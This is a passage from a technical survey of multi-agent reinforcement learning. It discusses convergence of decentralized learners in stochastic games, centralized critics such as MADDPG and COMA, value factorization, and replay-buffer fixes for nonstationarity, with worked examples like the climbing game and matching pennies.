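Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for two-player zero-sum stochastic games. Their players use policy gradient methods, which estimate from completed episodes how to change a policy's parameters to increase its reward. To come within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium, the slow player uses a step size of about $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player about $\epsilon^6$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, these are about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ and $10^{-6}$, so the fast player's step size is about 32,000 times larger. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the game, though Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to minimize it.

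The proof requires the fast player to reach an approximate best response. Gradient ascent can find one because, in these games, every local optimum for a player is also global while the opponent's policy is fixed. The slow player therefore behaves almost as if it always faced a best response, and its policies are close to equilibrium on average over the run. The theorem does not guarantee that the slow player's last policy is close to equilibrium, and it gives no guarantee for the fast player's policies. To get a good policy for each player, the designer can run the method a second time with the roles reversed.

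The players also have to agree beforehand on who will be slow. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, regard this as implicit coordination and list several methods that depend on such an asymmetry, including one by Leslie and Collins (2003). Their own method gives both players the same step sizes, and each player learns two things at different speeds. On the $c$th visit to state $s$, after action $a$ leads to reward $r$ and state $s'$, player $i$ makes the updates

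$$q_i(s,a) \leftarrow q_i(s,a) + \frac{\alpha_c}{\pi_i(a \mid s)} \left( r + \gamma\, v_i(s') - q_i(s,a) \right)$$

$$v_i(s) \leftarrow v_i(s) + \beta_c \left( \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid s)\, q_i(s,b) - v_i(s) \right)$$

where the fraction in the first line is never allowed to exceed 1. The action values $q_i$ change quickly and the state values $v_i$ slowly. Players choose actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with $q_i$. Dividing by the action's probability, an idea from another paper by Leslie and Collins (2005), makes the estimates for rare and common actions change at the same average rate. Uneven rates were what allowed the Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma to drift into cooperation.

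In a stochastic game, the players' choice in each state is like a one-state game whose payoffs include the value of the next state. These payoffs change as the players learn, but because $v_i$ changes slowly, they stay almost fixed while the players adapt to each other. The players are in effect repeating the same zero-sum game, and learning with smooth exploration converges in such games. Each player still faces a changing opponent, since both strategies change at the same speed. The slow values remove only the nonstationarity of future payoffs, and convergence despite the changing opponent relies on the game being zero-sum.

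Sayin and colleagues proved that the value estimates converge to the equilibrium values, and weighted averages of the players' strategies to an equilibrium, if exploration fades slowly enough and every state keeps recurring whatever the players do. If exploration never fades completely, or states recur less reliably, they proved convergence only to a neighborhood of equilibrium. A player using the method also learns a best response to any opponent whose strategy converges.

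In the simulations, with five states and three actions per player, $\alpha_c$ was $1/c^{0.9}$ and $\beta_c$ was $1/c$, and the values converged as the theorem predicts. With these step sizes, $\alpha_c$ is only about twice $\beta_c$ after 1,000 visits to a state, and it does not become ten times as large until the ten-billionth visit. The theorem also allows $\alpha_c = 1/c^{0.6}$, which makes it ten times as large after about 316 visits. The theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit and gives no bound on the number of visits needed. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) provides a finite-sample analysis of a related method, in which the speeds of the policy and its value estimates can differ by a constant factor instead of a growing one.

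### Policies that stay fixed for a while

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, make each agent's environment exactly stationary for limited periods. Their algorithm divides time into exploration phases:

1. During a phase, each agent keeps one deterministic policy and occasionally tries a random action. The other agents' behavior therefore has fixed probabilities, and ordinary Q-learning approaches the correct values.
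2. At the end of the phase, an agent keeps its policy if its estimates show that the policy is close to a best response.
3. Otherwise, it keeps the policy anyway with probability $\lambda$, called inertia, and switches to a near-best response with probability $1 - \lambda$.
4. The agents reset their estimates if necessary, and the next phase begins.

Inertia prevents agents from repeatedly thwarting each other by switching at the same time. Suppose two friends who want to attend the same concert have chosen different ones. Each one's best response is to switch, but if both switch, they miss each other again. With $\lambda = 0.5$, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them switches after a phase, so they need two phases on average to meet.

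The method works in weakly acyclic games, where agents starting from any set of deterministic policies can reach an equilibrium by switching one at a time, each to a best response that improves on its current policy. The agents may cycle for a while, but random switching eventually leads them to an equilibrium. Arslan and Yüksel proved that the probability of being at an equilibrium approaches 1 as the phases get longer, provided that the agents can reach every state from every other and that the experimentation rate and the tolerance for "near-best" are small enough. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) adds an analysis for limited experience.

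Games with a shared reward are weakly acyclic, but agents may reach a poor equilibrium. In the climbing game, for example, agents that reach "both b" stay there even though "both a" is better. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) points out the same problem and proposes an algorithm designed to find a team's best joint policy.

The agents must also begin and end their phases together. They don't need to communicate during learning, or even know that other agents exist, but someone has to give them the same schedule. Sayin and colleagues count this shared schedule as coordination too.

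### Markov potential games

In some games, the agents can all change their policies at once and still make steady progress. A Markov potential game has a single function $\Phi$ of everyone's policies that records each agent's gains. If agent $i$ alone changes its policy from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$, then

$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

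In a team, $\Phi$ is the shared expected reward. Agents with different rewards can also have a potential. For example, if drivers choose between roads and each road's delay depends only on how many drivers use it, a suitable sum of the delays can serve as the potential.

Policy gradient methods suit these games because agent $i$'s gradient with respect to its own policy is the same whether it uses $V_i$ or $\Phi$, as differentiating the equation shows. When all the agents follow their own gradients, they are therefore jointly performing gradient ascent on $\Phi$, and none of them needs to know $\Phi$ to do so. With exact gradients and small enough steps, $\Phi$ rises with every update until no agent can improve by following its gradient. As in the zero-sum case, an agent facing fixed opponents has no inferior local optimum, as long as the starting distribution gives every state some probability.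 Each agent is therefore playing a best response at this point, and the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Each agent's environment changes throughout this process, and an agent's reward can fall because of what the others do. The guarantee requires all the changes to raise the same function, but it doesn't require the environment to be nearly stationary. The method may reach an inferior equilibrium, as exploration phases may. In the climbing game, gradient ascent from random play also ends at "both b".

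Markov potential games with finitely many states are weakly acyclic, as *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) notes, so exploration phases work in them as well.

### V-learning and correlated equilibrium

*V-Learning* (2021) uses adversarial bandit algorithms, which are designed for changing rewards and have low regret even if an adversary chooses the reward of every action in every round. Each agent runs a separate copy of such an algorithm for every state and step of an episode. The payoff for each copy is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. An agent stores one value per state and step, while Q-learning also needs a separate value for each action. It uses only its own observations.

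V-learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of any finite stochastic game with fixed-length episodes, to within $\epsilon$. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes it needs is of the order

$$\frac{H^5 S A}{\epsilon^2}$$

for $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states and at most $A$ actions per agent. The bound does not grow with the number of agents. For ten robots with six actions each, $A$ is six, however many joint actions there are. Longer episodes are costly, since doubling $H$ multiplies the bound by 32.

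A version with $A^2$ in place of $A$ finds a correlated equilibrium, which is a stricter condition because an agent may see its recommended action before deciding whether to follow it. To reach one, agents use bandit algorithms with low "swap regret", which compares an agent's results with the reward it would have received by replacing every use of one action with another. Garrido-Merchán observes that people often say ordinary no-regret learning reaches correlated equilibria when it reaches only coarse ones.

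The concert game shows how these equilibria differ from Nash equilibria. Suppose each friend earns 2 if they meet at that friend's favorite concert, 1 if they meet at the other, and nothing if they miss each other. If both watch the same coin toss and use it to choose the concert, each earns 1.5 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the coin. Without a common signal, the Nash equilibria are to always go to one friend's favorite or to randomize independently, in which case each earns only 2/3 on average.

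V-learning agents also need a common signal, but only after they have finished learning. To play the final policy, they all start with the same randomly chosen past episode as a reference. At each state they reach, they use shared random numbers to pick one of their visits to that state before the reference episode, and each agent acts as it did on that visit. The episode containing that visit becomes the reference for the next step. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same procedure in a simpler version of the algorithm.

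This is compatible with the hardness results, even though low regret and coarse correlated equilibrium are two descriptions of the same thing. Foster and colleagues explain that their theorems rule out equilibria that are mixtures of a reasonably small number of independent policies. V-learning's final policy can be a mixture of $K^{KHS+1}$ of them after $K$ episodes. Even with 100 episodes, two steps and one state, that is more than $10^{400}$ policies. The shared random numbers let the agents draw from this mixture without listing it.

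During the learning phase, the agents act independently, so the hardness results do apply, and V-learning cannot guarantee low regret. If the agents can keep using shared random numbers, they can limit their total regret by playing the final policy in the remaining episodes. Out of a million episodes, for example, they could learn for 10,000 and play the final policy in the other 990,000. In general, learning for $T^{2/3}$ of $T$ episodes keeps total regret to the order of $T^{2/3}$.

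More recent work adapts such methods to games with special structure. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) studies games where an agent's reward depends on its own action and a summary of the other agents' actions, such as total demand. Its version of V-learning reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium in a number of episodes that again does not grow exponentially with the number of agents.

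### Stationarity is not enough

The positive results differ in what they require and what they deliver:

| Method | Games covered | What it reaches | What the agents must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slow player and a fast player | Two-player zero-sum | Near-equilibrium policies for the slow player | Agreement on who is slow |
| Slow value estimates | Two-player zero-sum | Nash equilibrium, in averaged strategies | The same kind of learning rule |
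| Exploration phases | Weakly acyclic | A Nash equilibrium, possibly a poor one | A schedule |
| Policy gradient | Markov potential | A Nash equilibrium, possibly a poor one | Small enough step sizes |
| V-learning | All finite games with fixed-length episodes | A correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium | Random numbers after learning |

The first three make part of the learning problem nearly stationary, but they also depend on the structure of the game. Matching pennies shows why they must. If both players use exploration phases, each faces a perfectly stationary environment during every phase and correctly learns its best response. They still cycle forever, as simple Q-learners do, because the game has no deterministic equilibrium where they could stop.

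## Training with a centralized critic

Designers often train all agents together in a simulator, where every agent's observations and actions are available. A centralized critic is a value estimate that uses this information during training. Researchers commonly present it as a remedy for nonstationarity. It keeps old experience from going out of date in one respect, but the values it estimates still change as the agents learn. On average, it changes each agent's policy in the same direction as an accurate critic that uses only the information available to that agent.

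### Actors and critics

An actor-critic method trains two things at once. The actor is a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The critic estimates how much reward will follow each action. The actor's parameters move along the policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, Q(h, a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) \,\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and $h$ is the agent's history of observations and actions. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the direction that makes action $a$ more likely, and the critic's value $Q(h,a)$ determines how strongly to push that way. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, actions with above-average values tend to gain at the expense of the rest.

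A method can also subtract a baseline $b$ from $Q$ to reduce noise. If $b$ does not depend on the action, the average direction stays the same, because

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

In independent actor-critic, each agent has its own actor and critic, and both take only that agent's history as input. The agent needs only the actor to choose its actions, so the designer can give the critic extra information during training and discard the critic afterwards. This is called centralized training with decentralized execution. Ordinary Q-learning does not allow this as easily, because the agent also uses its value estimates to choose actions, so they cannot depend on information it will lack after training.

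### What conditioning on actions makes stationary

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, introduced an algorithm called MADDPG, in which each agent has a critic that sees everyone's observations and actions. Their main argument for it is that, once all the actions are known, the next state does not depend on the policies that chose them:

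$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_N, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_N, \pi_1', \ldots, \pi_N')$$

In the corridor where a second robot sometimes blocks the way, the chance that a step succeeds drops from 0.8 to 0.4 for an agent that cannot observe the robot when the robot's policy changes. For a critic that receives the robot's action as input, a step succeeds if the robot is not blocking and fails if it is, both before and after the change.

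MADDPG trains on samples from a replay buffer. An independent learner's old samples reflect the other agents' old policies, but MADDPG's samples include every agent's actions, so they remain a correct record of what those actions lead to.

The critic, however, has to predict later rewards as well as the next state. MADDPG trains agent $i$'s critic to match the target

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(x', a_1', \ldots, a_N'), \qquad a_k' = \mu_k'(o_k')$$

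Here $x'$ is the information available to the critic at the next step, such as all the agents' observations, and $o_k'$ is agent $k$'s own observation. The functions $\mu_k'$ and $Q_i'$ are slowly updated copies of the agents' policies and the critic. In the experiments, each update moved the copies 1% of the way toward the current versions.

The next actions $a_k'$ come from the agents' policies, so the target changes when those policies do. Suppose two players play two rounds of matching pennies with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the matcher always shows heads in the second round. If the mismatcher shows heads 80% of the time in that round, "both show heads" in the first round is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 1.54$ to the matcher. If the mismatcher later learns to show heads only 30% of the time in the second round, the same joint action is worth $1 + 0.9 \times (-0.4) = 0.64$. The critic's old estimate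 is now wrong, even though the rules are the same and the critic's input includes both players' actions. Choosing the next actions with recent policies helps keep the critic's estimates current, but the target still changes as the agents learn. Joint values are independent of the policies only when no later decisions matter, as in the last round.

The actor has a further problem, even in a one-round game, because its best action depends on what the other agents will do, as a joint-action learner's does. When MADDPG updates an actor, it uses the critic to estimate how changing that agent's action would affect the agent's value, and takes the other agents' actions from the replay buffer. The actor therefore adapts partly to policies that the others may no longer follow.

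*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), states that MADDPG agents perceive the environment as stationary. This is correct for transitions and immediate rewards but not for long-term values. The idea remains popular, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes accounting for other agents' actions as MADDPG does as critical in nonstationary environments. MADDPG itself has become less popular, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), but many later algorithms have adopted its centralized critic.

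#### A speaker and a listener

Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG on several tasks, including one in which a speaker knows which of three colored landmarks is the target and a listener has to go there. The listener can see the landmarks but does not know which is the target, so it depends on the speaker's messages. After 25,000 training episodes, the listener trained with MADDPG reached the target 84.0% of the time. The listener trained with DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends, reached it 32.0% of the time, and four other independent methods scored between 13.6% and 24.8%. Listeners trained with the independent methods typically learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks.

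Lowe and colleagues suggest that the independent methods lacked a consistent learning signal. If the speaker names the right color but the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker is penalized for a correct message. A critic that receives the listener's movements as input can distinguish the listener's errors from the speaker's.

Computing the target for MADDPG's critic normally requires the other agents' policies. Lowe and colleagues also tried a version in which each agent learned to predict the others' actions from their past behavior. This version succeeded as often as the original, although some predictions were inaccurate. Training still required the other agents' observations and actions, which a real competitor would be unlikely to share.

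### Working out who earned the reward

When a team shares one reward, an agent may be rewarded for a teammate's good action or penalized for a teammate's mistake. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, developed a method called COMA to address this problem. It uses one centralized critic for the whole team and gives each agent its own baseline. For agent $i$, the actor's update replaces $Q$ with the advantage

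$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\, Q(s, b, a_{-i})$$

The second term is the team's expected reward if agent $i$ resampled its action from its policy while the other agents' actions stayed the same.

Suppose a teammate's shot is worth 10 to the team if it hits, and agent $i$ can add 2 by shooting too. Agent $i$ currently shoots half the time.

| | Teammate hits | Teammate misses |
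|---|---|---|
| Team reward if agent $i$ shoots | 12 | 2 |
| Team reward if agent $i$ waits | 10 | 0 |
| Baseline | 11 | 1 |
| Advantage of shooting | +1 | +1 |
| Advantage of waiting | −1 | −1 |

The team reward alone makes waiting look better when the teammate hits than shooting does when the teammate misses. The advantage correctly favors shooting whether the teammate hits or misses. The baseline depends on the other agents' actions but not on agent $i$'s own, so subtracting it doesn't change the average direction of the update.

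To calculate the baseline, COMA needs a value for each action the agent could take. Its critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each of the agent's own actions. For ten robots with six actions each, the critic needs six outputs, whereas one output per joint action would require more than 60 million.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small battles from the video game StarCraft, where each learner controlled one unit and the enemy followed fixed rules. Each learner's actor received information only from within its unit's shooting range. The table gives the percentage of battles each method won at the end of training, averaged over 35 runs.

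| Team | Independent critics, state values | Independent critics, action values | Central critic, state values | Central critic, state and action values | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

COMA's win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than that of the version in the column before it, which lacked the counterfactual baseline. The central critic that estimated only state values also did better than the independent critics, even though it did not take any agent's actions as input. The stationarity argument cannot explain this improvement, because it requires the critic to receive those actions. A more likely explanation is that only the central critic received information about the whole battlefield.

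### Why both kinds of critic push the same way

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proves that centralized and independent critics give equal expected policy gradients if both are accurate for the agents' current policies and both use histories. An independent critic uses only its own agent's history, while a centralized critic uses all agents' histories.

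The proof is short for a game with one state and one round. Let $Q(a_i, a_{-i})$ be the value of a joint action. With a centralized critic, agent $i$'s expected gradient is

$$g_i = \sum_{a_i} \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_i(a_i)\, \pi_{-i}(a_{-i})\, Q(a_i, a_{-i})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i)$$

Agent $i$ chooses without seeing the others' actions, so $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i)$ does not depend on $a_{-i}$ and can move outside the inner sum:

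$$g_i = \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i) \left[ \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i})\, Q(a_i, a_{-i}) \right]$$

The expression in brackets is the average value of $a_i$ against the other agents' current policies. An independent critic learns exactly this average, so the gradients are the same. In longer games, the average also covers the other agents' possible histories.

#### The climbing game again

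Suppose both agents in the climbing game start by choosing actions at random. Each actor stores one adjustable preference per action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these preferences. The gradient for each preference is the action's probability times the difference between that action's value and the average value of all three actions.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
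| Row agent's average value | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| Row agent's gradient | −0.96 | −0.74 | +1.70 |
| Column agent's average value | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| Column agent's gradient | −0.96 | −1.41 | +2.37 |

Both agents become less likely to play a, the action needed for the best outcome, and more likely to play c. The centralized critic has learned that "both a" is worth 11, but this knowledge helps no more than it did for the joint-action learners, because each agent's updates average over its partner's random choices. COMA's baseline does not help because it cannot change the average direction of the updates.

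In 50 runs per method, Lyu and colleagues found that actors with either kind of critic settled on "both c", which gives a reward of 5. With longer training, they might have moved to "both b", as happened in Claus and Boutilier's experiment. A single controller that chose both agents' actions always learned "both a".

Earlier researchers had suggested that centralized critics encourage cooperation, often by analogy with a central controller. Lyu and colleagues reply that the analogy fails because separate actors cannot act on the critic's information about joint actions. They also find the result reassuring in one respect, because it means the critic will not push the actors toward a joint policy that only a central controller could carry out.

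Foerster and colleagues proved that COMA converges to a local optimum if the critic learns sufficiently faster than the actors, among other conditions, and they called the centralized critic essential to the proof. The equality of the gradients suggests that accurate independent critics could serve the same purpose. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) add in an extended analysis, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that COMA's proof is correct only when the environment is fully observable.

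### Noisier updates from a centralized critic

Although the average update is the same, individual updates vary at least as much with a centralized critic as with a decentralized one. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a "morning game", in which one agent chooses cereal or pickles and the other chooses milk or vodka. The reward is 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and 0 for the other combinations.

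If the second agent chooses between milk and vodka at random, an independent critic always assigns cereal a value of 1.5. A centralized critic assigns it 3 when the second agent picks milk and 0 when it picks vodka. The average is still 1.5, but the value has a variance of 2.25. If the first agent also chooses at random, subtracting COMA's baseline gives cereal an advantage of either 1.5 or −0.5, which reduces the variance to 1.

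For any one-round game, the difference in the total variance of a single update, without baselines, is

$$\text{Var}(g_{\text{central}}) - \text{Var}(g_{\text{independent}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \text{Var}\big(Q(a_i, a_{-i}) \mid a_i\big)\, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i) \rVert^2 \right]$$

which cannot be negative. Other agents' observations add variance in the same way as their actions. In another of Lyu and colleagues' examples, two agents each see a random bit and try to guess the other's. They receive 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. No policy can do better than chance, so an independent critic gives every action a value of zero. A centralized critic sees both bits and knows whether the guesses are right, which gives its values a variance of 50 without telling the agents anything they can use.

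These results assume accurate critics, and accuracy is usually easier to achieve with a centralized critic. Suppose the second agent in the morning game begins to choose milk 90% of the time. The average value of cereal rises to 2.7, and an independent critic's estimate is wrong until it has seen enough new results. The centralized critic's values of 3 and 0 are still correct, and 3 comes up more often. Both methods have to average over the partner's behavior, but an independent critic does this while learning its values, and with a centralized critic the averaging happens in the actor's updates.

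In practice, the choice is therefore between the bias of outdated estimates and the variance of individual updates. In multi-step games, any critic can be out of date, because the values it learns depend on current policies. Lyu and colleagues expect centralized critics to handle this better in teams of moderate size, but the critics' inputs and the variance of the updates can both grow with the number of agents.

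### Critics that see only the state

Many centralized critics, including versions of COMA and MADDPG, take the true state as input and leave out the agents' histories. The state includes facts hidden from the agents, but it does not record what they have observed, and their later actions depend on those observations.

The 2024 analysis uses a game called Dec-Tiger to show the resulting error. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and two agents can listen or open a door. When both listen, they receive a reward of −2, and each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. The episode ends when either agent opens a door. If they open doors at the same time, they receive 20 if both choose the safe door, −50 if both choose the tiger's door and −100 if they choose different doors. Suppose each agent's policy is to listen twice and then open the door that seems safer, choosing at random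 if it has heard the tiger once on each side.

At the start, listening is worth −16.175. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they can be 99.9% sure where it is, and opening the right-hand door together is worth 19.93 on average. Listening once more before opening it would therefore be worth about 17.9. A critic that receives only the tiger's position assigns listening a value of −18.175 whether the agents know nothing or are almost certain, so it gives the actors poor guidance about when to gather information.

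Lyu and colleagues proved that this error can bias the policy gradient, making its average direction wrong. Accurate critics given both the state and every agent's history avoid the bias, but their updates have the highest variance of the unbiased critic types. The researchers still recommend them as the default for unfamiliar tasks, because the state makes values easier to learn.

The bias may be small if an agent's latest observation contains almost all the information it needs. In many StarCraft battles, for example, distant units rarely affect what a unit should do. Critics given only the state performed best in most of the StarCraft scenarios that Lyu and colleagues tested with COMA.

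### Experiments with both kinds of critic

Across most of their other tasks, Lyu and colleagues found little difference between independent critics and centralized ones based on histories. They usually ran each method 20 times. Where the two did differ, the independent critics were generally more reliable:

- In Dec-Tiger, agents with a centralized critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door immediately. By the game's payoffs, this earns −15 on average. Agents with independent critics did better.
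- In a maze where agents earn rewards by cleaning new cells, the best plan is to split up. With a centralized critic, both agents took the longer path.
- In a task where agents have to catch a moving target at the same time, the centralized critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 by 4 cells to 12 by 12.

In another task, two agents had to work together to push a heavy box to either a near destination worth 10 or a far one worth 100. With both kinds of history-based critic, the agents settled for the near destination, as the gradient result would suggest. In the 2024 experiments, agents trained with a critic given only the state reached the far one. Lyu and colleagues suggest that bias and variance can occasionally help agents escape a poor equilibrium, but agents trained with the same type of critic did not learn to cooperate in a recycling task.

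The results may be compatible with MADDPG's large advantage in the speaker-listener task, because the equality theorem compares accurate critics trained on the agents' current behavior. MADDPG and DDPG both learn from replay buffers, where a record of the other agents' actions keeps old samples useful, so a centralized critic may have a real advantage there. Lowe and colleagues did not test a centralized critic with methods that use only fresh experience, so their comparison does not settle whether it would also help those methods.

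### Splitting a joint value into separate ones

Value factorization applies centralized training to Q-learning. During training, the agents use the shared reward to learn a joint value $Q_{\text{tot}}$ for the team, built from separate values $Q_i$ that each depend only on one agent's history and action. After training, each agent chooses the action with its own highest $Q_i$.

This works only if the separate choices together form the best joint action according to $Q_{\text{tot}}$, a condition called individual-global-max. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes how two well-known methods guarantee it. Value-decomposition networks (VDN) add the separate values. QMIX combines them with a neural network that never lowers $Q_{\text{tot}}$ when one of the $Q_i$ rises, a restriction called a monotonicity constraint.

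Neither method can represent the climbing game. When the agents choose at random, the sum that best fits the payoffs predicts −9.22 for "both a" and 8.78 for "both c", although the true payoffs are 11 and 5. QMIX is more flexible but still has to rank the row agent's actions in the same order whatever the column agent does. In this game, a is better than b if the column agent plays a, and worse if it plays b.

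Hu and colleagues removed the monotonicity constraint from QMIX. Without it, a network can fit every payoff and still violate individual-global-max, for example by giving an agent's best action its lowest separate value. But in experiments with matrix games, agents reliably learned the best joint action when they mostly took their highest-valued actions and occasionally explored. The unconstrained version also outperformed monotonic methods on larger benchmarks.

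The theoretical explanation is less convincing. Hu and colleagues argue that, when exploration is nearly greedy, perfect fits that violate the condition are unstable saddle points, so learning moves away from them. But the loss they analyze is a weighted average of squared errors, which is never negative and is zero at every perfect fit. Each perfect fit is therefore a minimum of that loss, not a saddle point. This makes the experiments better evidence than the theorem for dropping the constraint. The analysis also assumes a single state with fixed payoffs, so it doesn't cover how future values change as agents learn in longer games.

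### After training ends

Centralized training requires access to every agent's observations and actions, or to the full state. Lyu and colleagues recommend independent critics when no simulator can provide this access. Even with such a simulator, the critic helps only during training, because the deployed agent uses just its actor.

The actor may have adapted closely to the agents it trained with. Lowe and colleagues warn that a policy like this can fail when other agents change their strategies, especially in competition. To make agents more robust, they trained two or three policies for each role and picked one at random in every episode. These ensembles performed better than single policies in head-to-head play.

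An ensemble prepares an agent for more varied opponents, but those opponents all come from the same training process. An opponent that keeps learning after deployment may come to behave unlike any of them. If the agent also keeps learning, it can usually see only its own observations, actions and rewards, so it is an independent learner again.

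## How independent learners fare in deep reinforcement learning

Independent learners that use neural networks often do about as well as agents trained with centralized methods, despite having no general guarantee of convergence. Their results depend heavily on the algorithm and the task. The first difficulty researchers encountered was that stored training data goes out of date as the other agents learn.

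### Old experience in the replay buffer

A deep Q-network trains on random samples from a replay buffer. Each sample records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Reusing samples gets more out of limited experience and keeps the network from fitting only the latest events. But an independent learner's samples also reflect what the other agents were doing at the time.

Suppose the matcher in matching pennies collected half its buffer while the mismatcher showed heads 80% of the time, and the other half after the mismatcher switched to 30%. Heads was worth 0.6 to the matcher in the first period and is worth −0.4 now. A network fitted to the whole buffer estimates the value of heads at 0.1 and tails at −0.1, so the matcher keeps showing heads.

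Some early researchers kept only small buffers of recent experience or turned replay off. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) proposed two methods that let agents keep using old data.

#### Importance weights

The first repair stores an extra number with each sample: the probability, at that time, of the actions the other agents took. During training, the algorithm multiplies the sample's squared error by

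$$w = \frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}$$

In the example, the weight is $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ for old rounds in which the mismatcher showed heads and $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$ for those in which it showed tails. With these weights, the old data gives the correct value for heads, $0.8 \times 0.375 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3.5 \times (-1) = -0.4$.

The drawback is that a few samples receive most of the total weight. By a standard approximation, 100 of these old samples are worth about 39 fresh ones. The weights also multiply across agents, so if four other agents' policies had all changed this much, 100 old samples would be worth about two fresh ones. Foerster and colleagues had this problem as their agents explored less and most weights fell close to zero. They limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2, which reduces variance but introduces bias. The weights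 are only approximate when agents cannot see the full state. Calculating them also requires the other agents' policies, so the agents are no longer strictly independent during training.

#### Fingerprints

The second fix gives the network a "fingerprint" showing when each sample was collected, made up of the training iteration and the exploration rate at that time. Ideally, the network would take the other agents' policies as input and learn separate values for each, but those policies are themselves large neural networks. The fingerprint only has to distinguish the policies that produced the samples in the buffer, and these form a single sequence in time.

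A date is normally not enough to predict a co-learner's behavior, because that behavior depends on what happened earlier. In a buffer, however, that history is fixed, so with dated samples the matcher's network can learn that heads was worth 0.6 early on and −0.4 later. The matcher can then use the later value when it acts.

#### Results in StarCraft

Foerster and colleagues tested both repairs in StarCraft battles between two teams of three or five marines. Each learner controlled one marine and saw only the area around it. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, and the exploration rate fell from 100% to 2% over the first 1,500.

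Agents with ordinary replay did better than agents without replay in every setting, even though the replayed data was stale. For networks without memory, fingerprints greatly improved performance and importance weights improved it slightly. Using both was no better than using fingerprints alone. For networks with memory, neither method helped in the three-marine battle, and the gains with five marines were smaller.

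A network with memory can partly infer how old a sample is. If its teammates are moving at random, for example, the episode probably comes from early in training. Foerster and colleagues found that a simple linear model could predict the exploration rate fairly well from such a network's internal state, even when the network received no fingerprint.

Amato also points out that agents with separate buffers train on different events. One agent may be learning from a success while its partner learns from a failure in another episode. Omidshafiei and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem by giving the agents buffers of equal size and the same random seeds, so that they all sample the same moments. This makes their updates more consistent but does not make the data any more recent.

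### Independent PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic method that avoids long-term replay. It collects a batch of experience with the current policies, makes several passes over the batch and then discards it. It also discourages large policy changes. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $A$ be the action's estimated advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

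$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a good action has a probability of 0.5, raising the probability above 0.6 brings no further gain. This is not a strict limit, because updates from other samples can still push the probability higher.

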